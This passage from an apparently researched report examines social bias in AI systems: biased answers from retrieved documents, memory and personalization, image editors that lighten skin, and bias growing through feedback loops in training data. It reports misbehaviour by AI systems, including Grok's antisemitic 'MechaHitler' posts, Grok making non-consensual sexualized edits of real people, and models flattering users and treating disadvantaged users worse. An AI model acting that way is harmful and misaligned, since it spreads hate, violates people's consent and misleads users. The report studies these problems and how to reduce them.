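The best simple remedy was to have another model write a neutral summary of the documents first. This lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 24.0 to 18.3 and GPT-3.5's from 14.5 to 6.4. Hu and colleagues had also found summaries the most effective of the methods they compared. Showing the model four examples of unbiased answers was less reliable and raised GPT-3.5's score to 25.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried preference training against gender bias, but this lowered the smaller Qwen model's score only to 21.7.

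### Ordinary documents can reduce bias

Few real archives consist of one-sentence stereotypes. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama-3-8B passages from Wikipedia or from C4, the web text used in several pretraining experiments. The model's overall bias score across three tests fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. Nine of the ten kinds of bias they measured declined, but socioeconomic bias increased.

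I don't think this contradicts the other two studies. Most ordinary passages don't endorse a stereotype, and they give the model something else to base its answer on. The documents' content seems to matter much more than whether a system uses retrieval.

However, bias rose when the researchers asked the model to reason step by step:

| Documents | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
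| None | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| C4 | 2.31 | 3.53 |

Without documents, reasoning barely changed the overall score, so the increase came from combining reasoning with documents. About 75% of the words in the model's explanations also appeared in the retrieved passages. Perhaps the model searched the passages for reasons to prefer one group and found a pretext, but would have ignored them if it had answered quickly.

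This could be important because current assistants often reason before answering. But Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment only once, mainly on a small model that wasn't designed for long reasoning. The o4-mini result suggests that reasoning models can still absorb stereotypes from documents, although o4-mini's score rose less than those of most of the larger Qwen models.

### Grok in July 2025

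The clearest public example of user posts affecting a chatbot through its context involves Grok. X users can bring Grok into a public thread, where it reads the other posts and replies. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a change it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the update accidentally restored some outdated instructions. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the "tone, context and language" of a post, and to reply as a human would. As a result, Grok put matching the earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly, and reinforced any hate speech already in the thread. The update was active for 16 hours.

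KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes the statement's description of the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, Grok had not learned antisemitism from X's users the way a chatbot might if a company retrained it on their conversations. Extremist posts had been appearing in threads all along, and the update changed how Grok responded to them. xAI could therefore fix the problem by removing the old instructions. After a retraining failure, it would have had to restore earlier weights or train the model again.

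Parts of this explanation remain unverified. xAI says it ran experiments to identify the instructions responsible, but the quoted statement includes no results. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, which is hard to explain by imitation of earlier posts alone. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a slightly different account at the time, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The model's weights must also have contributed, since instructions can only bring out language that a model can already produce.

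A few days later, "MechaHitler" appeared again in Grok's answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the newer Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". This time Grok gave the answer because it treated a joke about itself as evidence, without a hostile thread or an instruction to be provocative.

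### Unrequested changes to portraits

An uploaded photograph is also context. When a user asks an AI image editor to show someone in a business suit, the editor generates a new picture based on the photograph and the request. It should keep the face the same, but it can change features the user didn't mention.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three open image editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age ranges. They gave each editor the same 20 requests for every portrait, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the requests mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models compared each of the 5,040 edited pictures with the original.

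The AI judges rated the skin as lighter in 72% to 75% of edits to portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% of edits to portraits of East Asian people and 44% of edits to portraits of White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of edits to portraits of Indian people and 1% of edits to portraits of White people.

The percentages for skin tone probably make the changes sound larger than they looked. The AI judges used a scale on which 3 meant no change and anything higher meant lighter skin. If one judge gave a 3 and the other a 4, the average of 3.5 would count as lightening. People also rated 500 of the pictures. For these, the AI judges' average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, and the human averages from 3.18 to 3.22. People saw about a third as much lightening as the AI judges did.

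The difference between groups is better supported, because the human ratings also varied significantly by race. But each racial group had only 12 photographs, so a few unusual faces or lighting conditions could affect the result. Seo and colleagues present their figures as a controlled test, not an estimate of how often this happens to ordinary users.

They also tested job stereotypes by giving two of the editors photographs of a man and a woman, along with an occupation. The result matched the gender stereotype for that job 84% of the time with FLUX.2-dev and 86% with Qwen-Image-Edit. Choosing between the two people at random would match it about 50% of the time.

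Adding details such as skin tone, facial structure and hair to the requests reduced racial changes by FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed race and gender most. On a five-point scale of racial change, its score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people, but only 0.06 for White people, whose apparent race had rarely changed before. The added details also weakened the edits people had asked for. With this approach, some users would have to describe facial features that are already visible in their photographs.

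The experiment doesn't show why the editors lighten skin. Their training pictures may be part of the cause, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to train editors on different sets of pictures.

### Sexualized edits

It is less clear whether AI photo editors sexualize portraits without being asked. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that adjusting generated images to score higher with reward models could make them more sexualized, with different effects for women and men. Reward models might cause the same problem in photo editing, but the study tested generated people, not uploaded portraits.

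The evidence that people request such edits is much better. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) draws on about two million public conversations with Grok, collected between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and examines roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image. About 3% of these image conversations produced a sexualized picture of a real person without that person's consent. In 42% of those cases, users asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Others asked for a more revealing outfit or a different pose.

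Of the people targeted, 80.9% appeared to be women or girls, and 22.7% were private individuals. Someone who has never used Grok can become a target because another person supplies the photograph. Grok posts the result in a public thread, so the picture can keep circulating after the conversation ends.

The gender gap doesn't show that Grok was more likely to fulfill requests to sexualize women, because Fontana and colleagues counted the pictures Grok produced, which depend on whom users chose to target as well as on which requests Grok fulfilled. Testing Grok for bias would require sending it identical requests with photographs of men and women. The 3% figure may be too low, because images from 1,436 conversations were no longer available for analysis, and X or the users may have deleted some of the worst.

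## Stored memories and personal details

Many assistants save facts about a user and put them into later chats, so a single remark can influence that person's answers for months.

### From a remark to a later answer

A user might ask for quick dinner ideas "because I've got the kids on my own this week". Before that remark affects another answer, the system extracts it, stores it, selects it and inserts it into a later prompt, and a stereotype can enter at each step.

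In extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT can do this after each conversation and Claude at the end of each session. The model might write "User is a single mother" even if the user never mentioned their gender or a separation.

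After storing this guess, the system treats it as a fact. The stored note leaves out the words "this week" and stays until the user or the system changes it. ChatGPT's users can delete memories or turn the feature off, but first they have to notice that something is wrong.

Some products insert every memory each time. Others search for the memories most similar to the new question, as document retrieval does, but similarity is a crude guide to which memories are useful. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants audio to fall asleep to. The search finds a note that this user likes music with a strong rhythm, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. In the same way, a question about a job offer could bring up the note about the single mother.

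The system inserts the memories into the model's context, often with an instruction to personalize the answer. A model that follows this instruction might advise this user to ask for flexible hours before asking for more pay, much as the models in the salary study advised women.

The total effect of a memory depends on how often the system inserts it:

extra biased answers = later chats that include the memory × rise in the chance of a biased answer

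A memory that raises the chance by one percentage point would cause about ten extra biased answers over 1,000 chats.

Stored memories can lead an assistant to treat people unequally because of who they are, or to repeat a user's own prejudices. If a man complains about immigrants once and the assistant later slants its answers to suit him, he may be satisfied, but his prejudice will seem to have independent support.

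### Advantaged and disadvantaged profiles

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for unequal treatment by writing an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 descriptions of people. In one pair, the advantaged historian is a white man with inherited wealth and an endowed chair at an Ivy League university. The disadvantaged one is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay library fees. They gave these profiles to 15 models as memories.

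The researchers then gave the models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question is about Kevin, who unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. Kevin's feelings don't depend on who is asking, so a difference in accuracy between the two profiles is evidence of bias. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because human judges thought the answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

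Six models were significantly more accurate with the advantaged profiles, and one was more accurate with the disadvantaged ones:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
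| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

The other eight models showed no significant difference. Each of the 33 remaining questions is worth about three percentage points, so the gaps in the first six models range from about half a question to nearly two questions.

In three of those six models, adding any profile lowered scores much more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with the advantaged profiles and another 2.7 with the disadvantaged ones. Distraction may be part of the reason, since unrelated text can also lower scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44% when the researchers put other people's conversations before the questions.

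The paired profiles differ in race, gender, work, wealth and family, so it is hard to tell which details caused the gaps. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 81 short profiles that gave only age, gender, religion and race. DeepSeek-R1, which had one of the largest gaps before, now showed no significant differences. Mistral Large V2 was about six points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better for non-binary users than for men, while Qwen3-4B did slightly worse when it reasoned first.

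Adding a user's income, education or disability to short profiles made no significant difference in three models. But two of those models had shown no gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, so this doesn't rule out an effect in other models.

Fang and colleagues also tested advice by rewriting descriptions of upsetting situations as requests from the user. They scored the model's choice among four possible reactions against experts' rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advice was 0.10 worse for women than for men, or 0.04 worse when the model reasoned first. The paper describes the outcome both as right or wrong and as a score from 1 to 4, so the 0.10 could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of a point on that scale.

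### A first name compared with a life story

OpenAI's study of user names (Eloundou et al.) found much smaller effects. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes in ordinary chats was below 0.1%. GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and tone, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

However, across 66 tasks, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from a stored memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. Custom instructions are a text in which users describe themselves or how they want ChatGPT to respond. The study doesn't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that a test of one feature applies to another.

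The two studies can both be right because they gave models different information and different tasks. A first name only hints at someone's gender or race, whereas Fang's full profiles describe extreme privilege or hardship in detail. The results with short profiles suggest that this detail matters, at least for DeepSeek-R1. A question about feelings also gives a model more opportunity to draw on someone's life story than most everyday requests do.

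The studies also measure different things. OpenAI's main measure counts harmful stereotypes, so it would miss a wrong answer about Kevin. A test whose questions each have one correct answer can't detect a sexist story. Finally, Eloundou and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, and the one OpenAI model in Fang's main comparison, GPT-OSS 20B, showed no significant gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users.

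Most people's stored memories probably contain more detail than a name but less than one of Fang's profiles. Neither study shows how much bias such memories cause in a commercial product, but OpenAI did test GPT-5.5 for fairness toward users.

### Useful options that disappear

An assistant can also treat people unequally by leaving out useful options. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, the researchers collected the options that models suggested across all the profiles, about 20 in total, and had a language model mark which would be useful to each user. Then they measured how many of those useful options each personalized answer included.

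| Model | Useful options included, no profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% |

All 13 models in the study included fewer useful options when they had a user's profile. This alone doesn't show bias, because the drop could be the same for everyone. It may not be a fault either, since some people would rather have three well-chosen suggestions than a list of 20.

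To look for bias, the researchers compared the omissions between groups:

exclusion gap = share of a group who miss a useful option − share of everyone else who miss it

Wang and colleagues found that omissions varied significantly with gender, age and physical health, and concluded that personalization amplifies stereotypes. The figures in the table show the total loss of options, so they don't measure the size of that bias, which is the gap between groups. For example, if 60% of older users and 25% of other users missed a useful suggestion to retrain for a new job, the gap would be 35 percentage points.

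### Agreement with the user's own views

Memory can also add to the sycophancy that models learn from ratings. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then tested five models with the students' full chat histories, with memory profiles that a program extracted from those chats, and with neither.

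The test used ten personal conflicts based on posts to a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if its answer didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
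| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, a short memory profile increased agreement much more than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which could explain much of the difference. Some of the effect of chat history also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, computer-generated conversations raised Gemini's agreement rate by nine points and Llama's by 15.

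Jain and colleagues tested political views separately, using chat histories but not memory profiles. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each suggested policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely the answers matched their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. But the match improved by a quarter to half a point when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately, compared with when it inferred nothing. The effect could be larger if an assistant stored someone's politics as a memory, because it would no longer have to infer them, but the study didn't test this.

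Wang and colleagues put preferences directly into user profiles. They used a score from 0 to 100, where a lower score means the answer moved further toward what the user wanted to hear. Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1 to 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell less, from 99.5 to 64.6. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side, which is strong evidence that the stated preference drove the answers.

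These experiments also suggest that a profile describing the user has a larger effect than retrieved records of their conversations. On the original five-point version of the sycophancy scale, adding a profile lowered scores by 2.08 points, compared with 0.56 for adding retrieved conversations.

These results show that models often side with the user in a personal dispute or a choice between options, and sometimes adopt the user's politics, but none of them measures prejudice against a group. Safety training may make a model resist a stored racist opinion more firmly than a stored preference about careers or money. Researchers could test this by storing a prejudiced remark about a group, asking a neutral question about that group in a new chat, and comparing the answer with one from an account without the memory.

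### Memories that don't belong in the answer

A stereotype based on a memory can do less harm if the assistant uses that memory only when it is relevant, but models are poor at ignoring irrelevant memories. Feng and colleagues gave four models a user's request along with a stored preference and asked whether the preference should be ignored, taken into account or allowed to determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never rejected all of them.

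This test measures relevance, not bias. Recommending fast music to someone who wants to sleep is annoying but doesn't discriminate against anyone. The test still matters here because a model that can't ignore a user's taste in music may also fail to ignore their religion or gender.

Feng and colleagues propose that a model should consider why the user phrased the request as they did:

P(intent | request, memories) ∝ P(request | intent, memories) × P(intent | memories)

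Suppose memories suggest an 80% chance that a user wants rhythmic music and a 20% chance that they want something calm. People who want calm music might ask for sleep audio half the time, while those who want rhythmic music do so only 2% of the time. The chance that this user wants calm music then rises to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 86%

The method improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant. But it only checks whether a memory is relevant, so the model could still use a relevant memory in a stereotyped way.

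Wang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, having the model consider whether it needs the profile and memories before it answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised a score for avoiding irrelevant personal details from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but the share of useful options in the answers rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. An assistant can therefore stop mentioning a user's background but still narrow its advice because of it, which would make any bias harder to notice.

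### Sorting memories by subject

Hannoon and colleagues sorted the memories in the model's context under headings such as health, finance and employment, instead of presenting them as one long list. In the most successful version, a language model could also add its own headings, such as family. The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, on an existing set of problems designed to provoke misuse of memories.

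| Method | Memories used in unrelated answers | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| One long list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Flexible headings | 8.8 points lower | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced the misuse of memories in every model and slightly improved the use of relevant ones. Strict selection by similarity prevented far more misuse, but it also withheld most of the helpful memories.

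Grouping memories under headings barely reduced sycophancy. When a memory contained a belief that could sway the answer, the models failed 96.5% of the time with the plain list and about 95% with headings. These cases were chosen to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The small change makes sense because a belief about money filed under "finance" is still available when the user asks about money. Hannoon and colleagues measured relevance and agreement but not whether headings make answers fairer to different groups.

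Further training might reduce unequal treatment more directly. Fang and colleagues used only 500 examples to train two small models to prefer correct answers that ignored irrelevant user profiles. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point gap favoring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favoring disadvantaged users. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

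### What users prefer

Personal details often improve answers, which is a reason to store them. An assistant that remembers a nut allergy can leave out dangerous recipes, and users don't have to explain their jobs in every chat. Even some behavior that Wang and colleagues count as a risk, such as adapting to someone's mood, could be welcome from a companion chatbot.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer personalized answers. Its 87 participants compared answers to their own past questions, generated with and without memories from their ChatGPT use and recent lives. The final dataset contains 821 judgments.

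| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory to those without by 48.1% to 36.5%, and GPT-5.2's by 44.1% to 34.9%. But they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory, by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers had selected questions where memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer only 68% of the time.

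People tended to like answers that used relevant memories and to dislike those that made unwarranted assumptions about them. Developers who relied on automatic judges could miss this. In comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a widely available reward model 81%. Training an assistant to score well with such judges would probably make it overuse memories.

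Even reliable preference data wouldn't show whether personalization is fair, because the participants saw two answers to their own question but not the answer someone of another gender or race would have received.

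## Model output that returns as training data

A slanted answer based on a user's stored memories normally reaches only that user. But if they post it on a blog or forum, a crawler may copy it into a training set, and a later model may learn from it. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs help train it or its successors. Users shape the loop by choosing what to ask for and which answers to publish.

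Retraining a chatbot on its conversations with users creates the same loop, but faster and within one product. Developers can also create a loop without users by training a new model on text that an older one generated.

### Copying a bias and increasing it

When a model's output returns as training data, a bias grows only if the model exaggerates it. Suppose 2% of the texts people write about a job contain a stereotype, and the model puts the stereotype in exactly 2% of its own texts about that job. Mixing the two still gives 2%, however many times the cycle repeats.

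A simple calculation shows by how much. Let b be the biased share of the current training data, b₀ the biased share of what people write, r the share of new data that is model output, and k the factor by which the model exaggerates the bias. The next training set then has a biased share of

next b = (1 − r) × b₀ + r × k × b

The first part comes from people and the second from the model. If r × k is below 1, the share eventually settles at

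(1 − r) × b₀ ÷ (1 − r × k)

The table shows where it settles when b₀ is 2%.

| Model output in new data (r) | Model understates the bias (k = 0.6) | Model copies it (k = 1) | Model exaggerates it (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 2% | 10% |

The same exaggeration (k = 1.2) does little harm when half the new data comes from people, but it eventually multiplies the bias by five when only a fifth does (r = 80%). Even in that second case, the biased share would take about 17 rounds of training to rise from 2% to 6%. If models train only on model output, the share grows by a fifth each round without levelling off, and passes 12% after ten rounds from the same 2% start.

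This illustration works only for small shares, since a share of 90% can't grow to 108%. It also assumes that k stays constant and that people's own writing doesn't change.

### Why a model exaggerates

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses pictures of female healthcare workers to explain how a model can exaggerate the bias in its training data. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always chooses the likelier label will call all of them nurses. If people post the pictures with those labels, the next training set will contain too many nurses. A model that picks labels at random, in the proportions it learned, will call two-thirds of the women nurses and leave the bias as it was.

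Language models face a similar choice at every token. Many products have a setting called temperature, T, that controls it:

new odds = old odds^(1/T)

If "nurse" is twice as likely as "doctor", a model produces "nurse" 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5, and almost 100% near 0.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far a loop can drift. Suppose the bias in a model's output never differs from the bias in its training data by more than δ, and that this difference doesn't grow as the dataset does. The output can then never differ from the original human data by more than

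δ × (new human examples + new model examples) ÷ new human examples

If δ is one percentage point, the limit is two points when half the new examples come from people and five points when a fifth do.

They tested this by repeatedly retraining models on growing datasets. In the mildest case, a program sorted pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share it labeled as dogs had risen 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 0.3 percentage points when they supplied half.

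Gender bias grew much more in a picture-tagging model. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model labeled 90% of the people as women, before any of its output returned as training data. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and 95% when it supplied half. The loop therefore added only five to seven points of the total increase of 25 to 27 points. For activities with mostly men, the model's labels became more male.

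Toxicity did not increase in an experiment where a small GPT-2 model finished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and its output made up 80% of the new training data. Detoxify rated 23% of the human continuations as toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the rate was still 14.5% when the model sampled its words, but it fell to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most likely wording. Beam search favors common text, and toxic continuations were a minority in the data, so it produced fewer of them. It also made the text more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks more than doubled.

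GPT-2 thus had a k of about 0.6 for toxicity. Post-training usually makes an assistant even less toxic, so toxicity seems less likely than stereotyping to grow through this kind of loop. It could still grow if users ask for abusive text and then post it.

### Generations of image models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed longer chains of models, each learning from the one before. In one experiment, each model classified pictures of faces and supplied the labels for training the next. Within ten generations, accuracy fell from 57% to chance. The gap between groups in the rate of certain errors rose by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

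In another experiment, each image generator after the first trained only on its predecessor's pictures. When the first trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one gender eventually disappeared from the output. When it trained on FairFace, which balances race and gender, the pictures deteriorated but each group's share of them stayed the same.

The disappearance may matter less in practice, because the generated faces had stopped being useful for training other models within one to five generations, and a company would probably notice pictures that bad before releasing the generator. Wyllie and colleagues call their design a worst case, because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. The decline was much slower when half the training data was original. Selecting training pictures to balance the groups also reduced unfairness in several tests, though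 not consistently.

*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, a 2024 study, gradually replaced the real pictures in two captioned datasets, COCO and CC3M, with versions generated by Stable Diffusion. Bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone varied as the generated share increased, but it didn't consistently grow.

The two studies are compatible. Stable Diffusion made usable pictures, while many pictures in the longest chains were badly degraded. Replacing pictures in a dataset shows what might happen when a good generator's output first enters training data, but it is weaker evidence of what happens after many rounds.

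### Political news

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested whether training language models on earlier models' output could change their political leaning. Political leaning isn't social bias as defined here, but the same mechanism could affect both. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote its own version of each article, the next model trained on those versions, and this continued for ten generations.

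Only a third of the human-written news articles used for training were right-leaning, but a classifier judged 53.7% of the first model's articles right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. As with the picture tags, more of the distortion came from the first model than from repeated training on model output.

The bias was more likely to grow because the later models were trained on no human-written articles and every model always chose the most likely next word. The text also became repetitive and, by the tenth generation, largely incoherent, so the classifier's political ratings are less meaningful for the later generations.

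Keeping a random 10% of the real, human-written articles in each round of training changed the result. After ten generations, the right-leaning share was 41.9%, lower than at the start. Keeping all the earlier training data, both human and synthetic, gave a share of 42.7%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even though every round included 10% of the real articles. They conclude that preserving human data doesn't necessarily stop a bias from growing. But all the human articles in this test were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data. The result suggests that human data pulls a model toward the data's own leaning, which helps only if that leaning is acceptable.

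*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeated training on model output increased, reduced or reversed political bias, depending on the political lean of the human data. It also found that the properties of text from one kind of site, such as Reddit, had little influence on what models generated for another, such as Wikipedia. Repeated training on generated forum posts might therefore have little effect on how a model writes an encyclopedia article.

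### Professional biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the most direct test of social bias in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then generated biographies for the next round of training, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by writing a new one when given three real examples.

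In some runs, the same model kept training on its own output. In others, each round restarted from an earlier model, so only the data carried the bias forward. The researchers scored how differently the model recognized men's and women's professions from real biographies, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Training method | Human data only | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued biographies, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
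| Continued biographies, fresh start | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, fresh start | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

When the researchers trained repeatedly on the human biographies instead, the score stayed at roughly 11 to 13, so the synthetic text seems to have caused the increase. The model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors.

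A falling bias score doesn't always mean that a model has improved. In the third row, the score may have fallen only because the model was losing the ability to tell professions apart. By round 5, its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.

After one round of training on biographies continued by the same model, the bias score had risen by 2.7 points, while the knowledge score had barely changed. A developer who monitored only general performance could miss this early rise in bias.

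The increase didn't appear on every test. In the first row's model, one measure of gender bias doubled over five rounds, but the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues used one small model and one narrow collection of text, and the scores often moved by several points between rounds. They cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, the general loss of quality and variety that repeated training on model output can cause. Their experiment didn't test whether mixing in complete human biographies would have stopped the bias from growing.

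### How much of the web models now write

Whether these laboratory loops resemble real training depends largely on r. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and corrected for errors in their AI-text detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

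In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram. The Pew figure is the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that detectors miss and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Those choices could explain some of the gap, although Visokay and colleagues sampled all languages and found more AI text in English than in others.

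New web pages contain much more AI text than old ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. Bestvater's team found AI text on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the dated pages may not be typical.

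With these estimates, and with b₀ at 2% and k at 1.2, the formula gives a biased share of 2.1% if r is 24% and 2.2% if r is 35%. On these assumptions, today's web is far from the conditions in which bias grew quickly in laboratory loops. If the share of pages with AI text kept rising by about eight percentage points a year, it would reach 50% in late 2029.

The share of pages containing AI text isn't the same as r. A page counts as AI-edited even if a chatbot only corrected the grammar and a person supplied the opinions. Developers also don't use all pages equally. Only 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, those that other important sites link to, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. A company that prefers well-known sources will therefore collect less AI text, while one that deliberately adds synthetic data could have a much higher r than the web does.

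Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Such positive text probably dilutes the hostility in a web crawl, but it could still spread stereotypes, since these can be expressed politely.

### Loops outside the laboratory

There is no well-documented case of a social bias growing from one commercial model to the next because the first model's output became training data. Researchers have observed parts of the process, though neither of the following examples shows a bias increasing. Wyllie and colleagues mention unrealistic AI pictures of baby peacocks that crowded out real ones in image search results. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began watermarking a translation model's output because they were worried about the model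 learning from its own online translations.

The closest case is Grok 4's "MechaHitler" answer, which was influenced by an earlier version's posts, but through a web search rather than retraining. The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops in some high-risk systems, but the rule reflects concern about the risk rather than a proven case.

A web-wide loop would also involve many models, unlike most experiments. Training a model on its own output can damage it, and Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether training on a mixture of other models' output does too. If models exaggerate in different directions, some of their errors should cancel out. That wouldn't reduce a bias they share, such as recommending higher salaries for men, which all four models in the negotiation study did.

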